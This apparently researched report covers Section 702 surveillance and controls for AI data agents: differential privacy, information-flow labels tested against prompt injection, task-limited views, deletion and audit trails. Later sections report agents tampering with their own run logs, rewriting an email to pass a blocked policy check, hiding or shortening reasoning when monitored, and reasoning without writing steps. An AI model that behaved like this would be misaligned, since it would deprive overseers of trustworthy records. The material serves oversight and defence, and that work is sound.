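Software could also help the auditors. The government's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended in 2023 that the FBI explore machine learning to supplement its manual audits, and Congress later ordered a study of checking compliance in near-real time. The FBI's main system may be too old to support either. Employees described it to the inspector general as "antiquated" and "brittle", and the FBI plans to replace it but has not set a date.

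### A lapsed law and the proposals to renew it

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 when Congress failed to renew it. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continues because the law lets each yearly court approval run its full term. Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) reported that the current approval lasts until March 2027. In November, three senior officials, including the attorney general and the head of the CIA, wrote to Congress asking it to revive and extend the law.

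Supporters want to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes this plan as a way to avoid reforms that the incoming Congress would probably demand. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner are among those pushing for renewal before the new members arrive, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). By 18 November, Congress had not decided whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

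The main dispute, which has also divided courts, is whether the government should need a warrant to search the collected data for an American. In 2019, a federal appeals court suggested in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that it might, reasoning that every such query is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. A lower court later ruled in the same case that the government should have obtained a warrant. Croner (2025) called that decision flawed in *EDNY Opinion in Hasbajrami Undermines FISA 702*. The surveillance court has consistently held that no further check is necessary, and the Note agrees. In a reply to Croner on Just Security, Brennan Center writers dispute that national security depends on warrantless searches.

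A warrant would be a much stronger safeguard than a lawyer's approval, but what it covered would depend on the wording. If it were required only for search terms that identify an American, it would not cover searches by description, and an agency might again overlook a tool like the participants filter. The Brennan Center writers ask for a warrant before the government accesses Americans' communications, a requirement that could cover both cases.

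Patel and the Note disagree about much of the programme, but both criticise Congress for largely ignoring AI in its debate. Patel supports the Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bill now before Congress, but thinks lawmakers must also require agencies to disclose how their models perform and show that the limits on querying, masking and retention still work when analysts use the models.

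## Limits that hold however well the agent reasons

The Section 702 rules depend on recognising a query and judging the reason for it, and both are harder when an agent does the searching. Other controls limit which data reaches an agent or where its output can go. These work the same way regardless of the query's purpose or the model's capability.

### An agent can't conclude more than its data reveal

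Let *S* be a secret, *R* everything an agent has read, *C* its conclusion and *K* its background knowledge, including what the model learned in training. Information theory measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, and one bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. The data-processing inequality is

I(*S* ; *C* | *K*) ≤ I(*S* ; *R* | *K*).

The left side is how much the conclusion reveals about the secret, on average, to someone who already has the background knowledge. The right side is how much the reads reveal to that person. The agent draws its conclusion only from the reads and the background knowledge, so any information the conclusion contains about the secret must come from them.

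Suppose an agent at Norhaven knows that a merger is coming and considers eight rivals equally likely, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. Castell and one other rival have their headquarters in Turin. The travel table then narrows the eight companies to two, so it supplies 2 bits. Nobody can do better than an even chance of naming the right company from this evidence. A weak model may miss the connection and do much worse, while a stronger one will come closer to that limit, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it spent more effort on the same anonymous comments.

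Restricting what an agent reads therefore limits what any model can infer, including models that don't exist yet. But the inequality gives no protection once what the agent has read is enough to determine the secret. If the agent also finds a hotel bill from the street where Castell has its offices, no uncertainty remains, so the right side rises to the full 3 bits and a good enough model can name Castell with certainty. Norhaven's current model might miss the clue, but the next upgrade may catch it.

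How much the reads reveal also depends on *K*. Let *B* be Bell's pay, *M* the March payroll total and *A* the April total. For facts like *B* and *M* that are independent of each other, a formula in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* separates what the answer reveals alone from what earlier knowledge adds:

I(*A* ; *B* | *M*) = I(*A* ; *B*) + I(*B* ; *M* | *A*).

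The first term on the right is tiny because £5,500 is small relative to a total of £417,500. Nearly all the disclosure comes from the second term, which applies only to a reader who knows the March total. An administrator therefore has to know what the reader knows to calculate the limit. The administrator doesn't need this knowledge if they withhold everything connected with the secret, because then no one can learn anything about it from the reads.

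The system has to withhold data before the model reads it, as Millstone and colleagues' proxy did. Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *AgentSecBench* that if software removes a secret first, the model can reveal it only by guessing.

A limit on message size works the same way as a limit on reads. *L3M* (2026) describes a private agent that can read a project's source code but has no network connection, and a researcher agent that can search the web but can't see the code. The private agent sends the researcher a question and gets back a summary. If the private agent's messages total exactly *k* bytes, the researcher can't leak more than *k* bytes about the code, however many web pages it visits. This holds only if the timing and number of messages also reveal nothing and the agents don't share files.

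A limit of 200 bytes lets out at most 1,600 bits. That is very little of a large program, but a small limit can still let out too much. An entire secret can be a single bit, such as whether Norhaven is about to merge with Castell. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one record from a million.

### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy limits what statistics reveal about any one person, and it does so without a list of what the reader knows. It compares two databases, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one leaves out a single person's records. A method *M* of answering questions, which adds random noise, is ε-differentially private if

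P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*)

for every such pair of databases, in either order, and every set *O* of possible answers. A small ε means that the answers would have been almost equally likely without that person.

Even if a reader knows everyone else's records, the answers can multiply the reader's odds that Bell's records are included by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.01, a reader who starts out 50 percent sure can become at most 50.25 percent sure. The limit rises to 73 percent with ε = 1, so a larger ε gives weaker protection.

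For a count, the usual method is to add Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε, which is also the average size of the error. One person can change a count by at most 1, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that change.

Two properties make the method suitable for agents. First, the guarantee holds however long an agent reasons about the noisy answers and whatever it computes from them, including differences and averages. This defeats differencing and the reconstruction attacks that work on nearly exact answers. Second, privacy losses add up across answers, under what is called the composition rule. An answer with ε = 0.3 and another with ε = 0.2 together have ε = 0.5. An organisation can therefore set a total, called the privacy budget, and stop answering when it runs out.

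The budget is what makes differential privacy expensive. If the total is 1 and the agent divides it equally among its counts, the noise grows quickly:

| Number of counts | ε for each | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

A data agent can easily send 100 count queries while exploring a database. Each answer would then have noise of scale 100, and the typical error in a count of the Leeds staff would be larger than the office itself, which has 97 people.

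If the 100 counts cover separate groups, such as the staff of 100 different offices, each person affects only one count, so every count can use the full budget. Under a looser definition, which allows a small chance of a larger loss, the noise grows only with roughly the square root of the number of counts. Lahjouji and Colaco describe methods that start from the accuracy an analyst needs and use only as much of the budget as that requires. They found no method that combines a budget with the other protections an agent meets during a session, such as access rules and limits on document search.

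Totals need more noise than counts because one person can change them by more. Suppose nobody at Norhaven earns over £20,000 a month and the budget planner asks for the two Leeds payroll totals with ε = 0.5 each. The noise on each total has a scale of £20,000 / 0.5 = £40,000. This hides Bell's £5,500 well, but the planner can no longer find out why April cost more than March. Bell's pay was the reason for the increase, so no amount of tuning could have given the planner an exact explanation while keeping that pay hidden.

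### Questions that differential privacy doesn't fit

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about groups. An analysis might show that people on the night shift in Leeds are three times as likely to resign as other staff. A manager who reads it learns something about every night worker there, even one whose records the analysis left out. The definition is meant to allow this, because the result hardly depends on any single person and forbidding such findings would make statistics pointless.

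A secret can also be spread over several people's records. Lindqvist, Osei and Tan each took three flights to Turin. If Norhaven protected each flight with ε = 1, the guarantee for all nine flights together would be a factor of e⁹, or about 8,100, which is effectively no protection. A noisy count of flights to Turin, with an average error of 1, would clearly reveal unusual activity. Protecting each person's flights as a unit would reduce the factor to e³, or about 20, but would add noise to every count.

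Many tasks need individual records. A nurse who asks an agent for Moreau's medication needs Moreau's data, and an answer that would be almost the same without Moreau's record is useless. Finding a duplicate invoice or working out who will be hard to reach in April also requires individual records. An agent that can also open the original rows can bypass the budget, so the guarantee covers only agents that receive nothing except the noisy answers.

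Free text needs an extra step because it has no obvious unit to add or remove. One patient's illness may appear in several doctors' notes, sometimes only by implication. *PIMENTO* first has software turn the text into tables. A question such as how many patients got worse after starting a new HIV drug then becomes an SQL count, and the system can calculate how much noise to add. The protection depends on the conversion, because if the software mistakes one patient for two, that patient can change the count by 2 and the noise is too small.

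### Labels that spread with the data

Information-flow control for agents limits who can receive anything computed from sensitive data. Each item carries a label, much like a clearance level, and everything an agent computes from the item inherits that label. A gate checks the labels before releasing any output.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that list who may read each document. If Lindqvist, Osei and Tan may read one document, and Osei, Tan and Bell may read another, only Osei and Tan may receive a summary of both. A gate that checks these labels stops the agent from emailing the summary to Bell, and nobody has to work out what the summary implies.

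Labels don't by themselves stop an agent from giving users what it infers from data they are allowed to read. The analyst at Norhaven had permission to read the staff, travel and calendar tables, so anything an agent computes from them, including a paragraph about the merger, carries a label that allows the analyst to see it. The budget planner could read both payroll totals, so the planner may also receive the difference. Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that information-flow control is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both leaks that build up over several steps and inference over a session. This holds when the recipient lacks access to one of the sources. For someone entitled to all of them, the owner would have to give certain combinations a stricter label in advance, which requires knowing which combinations are dangerous.

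Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES that uses a second kind of label, for whether data comes from a trusted source. It was designed mainly to stop prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the agent in an email or web page. It works as follows:

1. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the model's current context, the software stores the data in a variable. The model sees only the variable's name.
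2. The model can pass the variable to another tool unopened, for example to forward an email it hasn't read.
3. If the model needs to know something about the contents, a separate model with no tools can read them and answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no.
4. Before each tool call, the gate compares the labels with a fixed policy and blocks forbidden calls.

They tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. The basic agent in the table has no variables.

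| | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no gate | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with gate | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with gate | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The gate stopped every attack in the benchmark, but with it the basic agent failed at most of the banking and Slack tasks. The attack figures exclude cases that Costa and colleagues found were scored incorrectly, and the completion rates come from runs without an attack. Hiding data in variables recovered some of the loss. Many of the remaining failures were intentional. For example, a banking task might tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. A stronger model also helped. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 percent. Today's models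 would probably do better.

The zeros show that untrusted text couldn't trigger a forbidden action, but they don't measure how much anyone could infer from the agent's output. The gate in these tests checked only tool calls and treated replies to the user as harmless. A data agent's replies are its main output, so an organisation would have to configure the gate to check them too, which the design allows.

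FIDES also doesn't stop an agent from revealing secrets through its choice of actions. Suppose an agent reads the merger file and, because the deal is going ahead, books the large boardroom for Thursday. The booking contains no text from the file, but anyone who can see the room calendar learns something about the deal. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such indirect flows, because doing so would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

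*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) measured the gap. FIDES missed 23 of 40 scenarios in which data influenced an agent's actions indirectly, and it wrongly flagged 94 of 140 scenarios in which nothing had flowed from the source to the output. The study's own tool, NeuroTaint, missed 3 and wrongly flagged 1. But NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 of the additional scenarios where several sources covered similar topics.

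### Why labels end up on everything

In ordinary software, a programmer can trace which variables went into a result. A language model mixes everything in its context, and *GIF* (2026) points out that any word may weakly affect any later one. The only completely safe rule is therefore to give each output the combined label of everything the model has read so far.

If an agent reads many documents, the combined label soon excludes almost everyone. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and each document is open to a random 90 percent of them. After reading 10 documents, the agent may show its output to about 350 people. After 20 documents, the number falls to about 120, and after 50, to about 5. Real permissions overlap more than this, so the decline is usually slower, but a single page from a merger folder that only six people can open reduces the number to at most six.

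Memory carries the problem into later sessions. *Kairos* (2026) gives anything an agent writes the merged labels of everything it read beforehand, because data could otherwise lose its label when the agent saves it in a note and reads it back. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes using one label for a whole session as sound but impractical for interactive agents. It labels individual items instead, and acknowledges that some labels will be too weak when the software misjudges an item's source.

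As with a session, one restricted sentence in a summary makes the whole summary restricted. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) suggests summarising trusted and untrusted material separately or tracking the source of each claim. The same methods could separate restricted material from the rest.

Dividing the work among several agents slows the spread of sensitive labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks, without a real language model, and counted the steps agents carried out under a sensitive label. Labels spread least when agents could message each other directly, because no agent in between picked up the label. Using more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But the number of connections to monitor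 could grow with the square of the number of agents, and even ideal connections didn't stop labels from spreading to steps that handled nothing sensitive.

Another approach is to find out which inputs the model used. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, trained software to judge this from a model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each part of the text draws on the others. When set to miss about 1 percent of the used inputs, Sightline identified 44 to 66 percent of the unused ones. In a test on an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels. But only 12 to 14 percent of the inputs in the programs the researchers studied were unused. Most labels on an output are there because the model used the data, so better tracking can't remove them.

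Someone therefore has to decide when to drop a label, a step security researchers call declassification. Declassifying a yes-or-no answer can be safe because the answer carries at most one bit. For a page of text, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses asking a person to approve the release. But that person has to judge what the text reveals, a judgement that labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

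Labels are more precise for SQL results because the query shows which columns went into them. In the main example in *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*, the finance department's agent uses customers' incomes to pick out 12,400 high-value customers and saves the list. The marketing department may not see incomes, but the list doesn't contain any, so an ordinary shared memory would hand it over. The proposed system saves each result with its lineage, meaning the tables, columns and filters behind it. If S(*a*) is the set of sensitive columns behind result *a*, and P(*d*) the set of columns that department *d* may read, the gate releases the result only if

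S(*a*) ⊆ P(*d*).

In simulations on two sets of tables, sharing saved results without recording their lineage (the columns behind each result) led to leak rates of 18.8 and 25.5 percent. With complete lineage, the rule reduces the rate to zero by design. Agents could still reuse a saved result for about 82 percent of requests, down from 96 percent. When the system recorded only half the columns, leak rates were still 16.3 and 10.3 percent, and they reached zero only when it recorded 75 to 90 percent of them. The rule also checks each result separately, so a department can still combine several permitted results to infer a forbidden one.

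### Views that contain only what the task needs

A view is a saved query that works like a table. Instead of giving an agent the original tables, an administrator can give it a view with only the rows and columns for its current task. For the question about who will be hard to reach in early April, Norhaven could use this one:

```
create view early_april as
select invited, day, hours
from   calendar
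where  day between '1 April' and '10 April'
```

The agent can still work out who is busy and when. It can't see the trips to Turin or the titles of meetings, so it has far less evidence of a merger, and by the data-processing inequality, no amount of reasoning can increase the information the remaining data carries about one. It may notice that Lindqvist, Osei and Tan keep meeting, which is a much weaker clue. It also can't fully answer the user's question about why they are busy.

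According to Lahjouji and Colaco, some companies already generate views like this automatically for large data warehouses and tie each one to a declared purpose. *PIMENTO* has a language model translate a written privacy policy into views, which a person can inspect before anyone uses them. The best models scored up to 89 percent on a measure that combines missed and unnecessary data, so the inspection matters. A user who lies about the purpose still gets only the data that the stated purpose allows.

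An agent often doesn't know at the start what data it will need. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent may discover a relevant source only after seeing its first results, and that two plans for the same task can need different permissions. In some of the systems they survey, the agent proposes a plan and receives only the permissions for that plan. Others give the agent a digital token that it can pass to a helper agent after removing permissions, but it can't add any. Neither approach helps much with a request such as "find anything unusual in last year's spending", because the agent may need every column.

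### Expiring access and deletion

An agent can combine the views it gets for different tasks. For example, it might get calendar data on Monday and travel data on Tuesday, and combine them if it still has both. Access that expires at the end of a task stops the agent from reading more, but doesn't delete what it has already saved. Zhou and Zhang note that a stored result can remain after the right to read its source has ended, and that a helper agent may continue after the main agent has changed its plan.

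The organisation therefore also has to delete what the agent made from the data. For the restricted notes of Norhaven's grievance meeting, that means finding and deleting:

- the embeddings of those notes in the search index
- the agent's Friday summary, and any later text that used it
- related notes in the agent's memory, and saved query results
- temporary data on the server that runs the model

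The last item is easy to overlook. A model server saves time by keeping intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which researchers cancelled part of a task and removed its text from the model's input. The leftover calculations still changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Redoing the calculations from the remaining text solved the problem every time.

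None of the controls that Lahjouji and Colaco surveyed deletes data that an agent has already written to its memory or an index. A lineage record would help to find the copies. The agent can rewrite a summary that mixes restricted and unrestricted material to leave out the restricted part, but nobody can take back what a colleague has already read in a report. Differentially private statistics can stay, because the privacy budget already accounts for anything that someone might compute from them.

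Deletion slows agents down because they have to repeat work and lose time savings like those OpenAI's agent gets from its memory.

### How the four controls compare

| Control | What it limits | What someone has to know | What work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | What statistics reveal about one person | Which records belong to whom, how far one person can change an answer, and how much of the budget remains | Looking up individuals, counting small groups accurately, exploring at length |
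| Information-flow labels | Who receives anything computed from the data | The right label for every source, and everything the agent has read | Sharing results after reading widely |
| Task-limited views that expire | What the agent can read, and so conclude, during a task | What the task needs | Open-ended searches and unexpected discoveries |
| Deletion of derived stores | What the agent can use in later tasks | Where every copy, summary and index is | Reusing earlier results |

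An agent that counts free beds at Moreau's hospital is the easiest case. A view without the diagnosis column keeps diagnoses from the agent and still lets it count beds. Labels can stop the nurses' own agent from passing diagnoses on.

Keeping Bell's pay secret requires either adding noise to the payroll totals or a rule that lets the planner see only one of them. Labels don't help because the planner is allowed to read both totals, and anyone who sees both can work out Bell's pay.

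For the merger, views are the most useful of the four. Most agents at Norhaven don't need Lindqvist's flight destinations from March, and deleting old notes stops them from getting these another way. But the travel desk's agent needs both the destinations and the travellers' identities to book flights. Anyone who can question that agent freely may still learn about the trips to Turin.

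## What an audit trail for an AI agent's analysis would have to record

Some agents need to see sensitive data to do their jobs. The travel desk's agent at Norhaven, for example, has to see who flew where. If word of the merger gets out, the company will want to know which agents had the clues, who was using those agents and what the agents concluded. The three-line log of analyst7's queries contains very little of this information. A better audit trail needs more fields, and engineers know how to fill in most but not all of them.

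### What an auditor has to establish

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, reduce an audit to five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They allow three verdicts on a rule: the agent followed it, the agent broke it, or the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. If a rule depends on a field the log never includes, the verdict will always be the third, however many events the log contains.

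Suppose Norhaven forbids agents to open payroll data without a manager's approval. A log that lists every payroll query but no approvals can't be used to enforce that rule. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent logs through a rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the checker had to fall back on general warnings and flagged 29.3 percent of the harmless runs.

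An organisation should therefore list its questions before it designs the log. For an agent that might infer protected facts, they lead to six requirements:

| Auditor's question | What the trail has to record | Can engineers build it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted this, and why? | The person and purpose behind the task, through every delegation | Yes on one platform, not across vendors |
| What could the agent have used? | The full read set, including passages it loaded but didn't cite | Yes |
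| What did it keep, and who used that later? | Derived stores created and used, with their sources | Yes for new notes, only partly for merged ones |
| What did it conclude, and about whom? | Conclusions, indexed by the people they concern | Partly, and only for conclusions it stated |
| Would it do the same again? | The model version, settings and instructions | Yes, as far as the vendor discloses them |
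| Has anyone changed the record? | Protection against alteration | Yes |

### Who asked, and what the agent read

A task may pass through several programs before a query reaches the database. Nian and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the user to an agent, an add-on skill, a tool and an outside service. If one agent hands the job to another, an ordinary log may record only the second. The platform can prevent this by giving each request a task number and attaching it, along with the user's identity, to every later step. It should also save the request in the user's own words, because a purpose the agent wrote afterwards might be wrong. When the chain crosses several vendors, each vendor holds only its own part of the record.

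If an audit trail doesn't record which agent wrote each part of a text, investigators can sometimes work it out afterward. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, which an auditor can later use to identify the agent. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of the text correctly. In a harsher test, with all the agents' identifiers removed, it attributed only 21 to 25 percent correctly, so it is a poor substitute for recording the agents' names.

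The trail also has to include failed attempts. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets approval on the second attempt. If the log held only the final email, it would look like an ordinary message. An agent at Norhaven that tried to open the merger folder, failed, and then turned to the travel table would deserve more attention than one that went straight to the travel table. The trail also has to count how many times each approval is used, since Shah and Kathrotia note that an agent that retries or restarts can use the same approval several times.

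The software around the model, called the harness, should record the read set. Shah and Kathrotia use the term for all the code that runs between one model call and the next. The harness assembles the context, so it has an exact list of the contents, whereas a model's account of what it read may be wrong. For each row or passage, the harness can save an identifier, the version, the time and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the content that changes if the content changes even slightly. After the agent answers, the harness can mark which passages the answer cited.

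Lahjouji and Colaco point out that sensitive values can also pass through the queries an agent writes, the arguments it gives to tools, its working notes and its messages to other agents. Programs the agent writes need their own entries in the audit trail because they can process thousands of rows without loading any into the agent's context.

A long task may outgrow the agent's context window, and the harness then replaces older text with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which these summaries kept on average only 17 percent of the limits users had set. Suppose the budget planner tells the agent not to work out anyone's individual pay, and the summary omits this instruction. If the agent then calculates Bell's pay, an auditor will need the context from before and after the summarization to find out why.

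Recording all this takes little time or space. Shah and Kathrotia built logging software for eight kinds of step, and the typical delay it added ranged from 12 to 82 millionths of a second. The entries averaged 524 bytes, so a task with a thousand steps would produce about half a megabyte. Saving the passages themselves takes more space, and a thousand screenshots can take gigabytes.

### What the agent kept and concluded

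Whenever an agent saves a note or summary, the harness can attach a list of the passages it came from, then add an entry each time an agent uses it. This becomes harder when the agent merges old notes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, finds that merging can destroy the list of sources just when an auditor most needs it, and that researchers have studied this part of the problem least. Merging can also remove restrictions on how an agent may use a note. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model in tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite. Storing a label with each note eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

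A merged note could list the sources of every note that went into it, but over time that list may grow to include many of the organisation's files. The organisation also has to keep the original conversation for as long as any note based on it exists, or the list will refer to records that have been deleted.

Conclusions are harder to record than reads because they are mixed into ordinary text. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, observe that a reviewer with a complete log of an agent's actions may still have to work out which parts matter for a particular conclusion. Their tool links each conclusion to the actions, files and checks that support it, though the model may have reached the conclusion another way.

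An organisation could also index the conclusions by the people they concern. Moreau could then ask the hospital what its agents had concluded about Moreau's health, which would be hard to find in a log arranged by user and time. Software can find names in answers, saved notes and messages between agents, but it will miss someone whom the agent describes only as the night worker who moved from Leeds. If the software worked out who that was, the company would have identified who wrote an anonymous survey comment in order to file it. The index should therefore include only people whom the agent named.

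### The model, its settings and a record that nobody can rewrite

The audit trail has to record the exact model, because a newer one may draw a conclusion that its predecessor missed. It also has to record the model's settings, since extra reasoning effort alone helped Claude Fable 5.2 identify more of the anonymous Reddit writers. It should also include the version of the harness, the software around the model, because Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which models' rankings changed when researchers used a different harness.

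A company that rents its model may know only the vendor's name for it. If the vendor changes or withdraws the model, the record will still identify the one the agent used, but the auditor may be unable to test it.

To protect the trail against alteration, the harness can link the records with hashes. If *r*ᵢ is record *i* and *H* the function that computes the hash, then

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

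Each hash depends on the one before it, so altering an old record causes a mismatch at that point in the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash to hide the change. A digital signature prevents this if the administrators don't hold the signing key. Nian and colleagues rank signed records as the strongest kind of protection and a log that anyone can edit as the weakest. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any protection against undetected changes, although the technology is old and fast. They report that one tool typically adds a delay of 8.3 milliseconds to check each action against a policy and write a signed record.

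The agent must not be able to write to the log either. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with the records of their own runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

### A sample record

Suppose Amara, an executive assistant at Norhaven, asks the scheduling agent which senior people will be hard to reach in early April. A record that met all six requirements might look like this:

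| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | T-4471, 26 March, 10:02 to 10:03 |
| Person | Amara, executive assistant, using her own permissions |
| Request | "Which senior people will be hard to reach in early April, and why?" |
| Delegation | Amara → scheduling agent → query agent |
| Read set | Staff: 3 rows. Travel: 9 rows (Lindqvist, Osei and Tan to Turin on 3, 17 and 24 March). Calendar: weekly "Heron" meeting; board meeting on 2 April. All as of 26 March, 10:02 |
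| Loaded but not cited | All 9 travel rows |
| Blocked or repeated attempts | None |
| Derived stores used | None |
| Derived stores created | Note N-118: "Lindqvist, Osei and Tan keep flying to Turin together." Sources: the 9 travel rows |
| Conclusion | Lindqvist, Osei and Tan will be busy with a weekly meeting, and the board meets for three hours on 2 April |
| People concerned | Lindqvist, Osei, Tan |
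| Model and settings | Office model 3.2, medium reasoning effort, instructions version 14, harness version 6.1 |
| Written reasoning | Vendor supplied a summary only |
| Protection | Previous hash 7c1e…, this hash 9f2c…, signed by the logging service |

From this record, an auditor can tell that the agent had the flights and the job titles in its context at the same time, although the answer mentions neither. The record also shows a note that wasn't needed to answer Amara's question. If a colleague asks about Castell in April and the agent uses the note, the new record will list N-118, and the auditor can trace it back to the travel rows even though the ordinary database log for April would be empty.

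The record doesn't mention Castell. The auditor has to add the location of Castell's headquarters to see what the rows imply, and can't tell whether the agent made that connection.

### Written reasoning as evidence

An auditor can look for the connection in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If it includes the words "Castell is based in Turin", the auditor has good evidence that the agent suspected something. But the agent may have made the connection without writing it down, so the absence of those words doesn't rule it out.

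In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

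Models can solve hard problems without writing out their steps. According to 凤凰网, the institute estimated that GPT-6 Astra could do this with maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model it had tested earlier. A Norhaven employee who knew where Castell was based could connect it with the three travellers in seconds, so a model may well make an inference like this without writing any steps down.

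Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them they were being monitored.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how design and training affect whether a model's written reasoning can be used to monitor it. Models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to a model's design also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can give it more control over what it writes, as can training on text from other models. The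 researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

Many customers can't save the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* found in May 2026 that OpenAI gave them only summaries of it, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left it out by default.

Auditors could also inspect the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading and writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning these numbers into readable text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking". He adds that improving, evaluating and deploying tools that inspect activations has become more urgent because models may put less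 of their thinking into words. Norhaven probably couldn't use such tools itself, because companies that rent a model don't normally get its activations.

### Running the task again without a record

An auditor can test whether a record influenced a conclusion by removing it and running the task again. This extends the idea of an indispensable record from SQL queries to agents:

1. Restore the data, the documents and the agent's memory as they were at the time.
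2. Run the task several times and count how often the agent reaches the conclusion.
3. Remove the record and everything derived from it, then run the task the same number of times.
4. Compare the two counts.

The repetition is necessary because a model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs can differ even if nothing has changed. Suppose an agent at Norhaven once wrote in a report that a deal with Castell was likely. Let *p*₁ be the share of runs in which it names Castell with the travel rows, *p*₀ the share without them, and *k* the number of runs of each kind. The estimated influence of the travel rows is *p*₁ − *p*₀, with a standard error of about

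√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) / *k*].

If the agent names Castell in 12 of 20 runs with the travel rows and in 4 of 20 without them, the difference is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of 14, so the travel rows almost certainly matter. If the true shares were 60 and 50 percent, the auditor would need nearly 400 runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, with tests that change something about a task and compare the results. They released a filtering method that makes the estimates more reliable when random variation would otherwise hide the effect.

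The cost rises quickly with the number of records. If a report on the night staff drew on 40 complaint letters, testing them with 20 runs for each letter and 20 with all of them would take 820 runs. At a dollar a run, the test would cost $820, which is reasonable for a serious investigation but not for routine review.

Removing records one at a time can also give the wrong answer. If the auditor removes any one of the nine flight records, the agent may still name Castell because the other eight also lead to Turin. All nine flights would then look irrelevant. There are 512 combinations of nine flights, and testing each one 20 times would take over 10,000 runs. Removing the whole travel table is more practical, but it shows only that the flights mattered, not which ones.

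A rerun shows how the agent tends to behave, but the original run may have been different. In the example, the agent sometimes names Castell without the travel rows, so the auditor can't be sure it relied on them the first time. The agent may also send different queries in each run, so the auditor needs a full copy of the old data, not just the rows in the read set.

Most importantly, the test works only for conclusions the agent stated. The agent told Amara nothing about a merger, so there is nothing to count. The auditor could restore the context and ask the model what the three travellers might be working on. A correct answer would show that the model could have inferred the merger on 26 March, but not that it did.

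### What existing standards and laws cover

OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for tracing what software does, has conventions for generative AI that provide standard names for the model, its settings, the amount of text it processed and the tools it called. Developers have to opt in to storing prompts and answers, partly because these can be sensitive. A company could therefore follow the conventions and still have no record of which data the agent read.

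Shah and Kathrotia compared this kind of trace with their own record format in 240 simulated tasks. Half the tasks contained a planted fault, such as a reused approval or a saved note that had lost its restrictions.

| What the log contains | Faulty tasks detected | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged | Step that caused the fault identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
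| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's full records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

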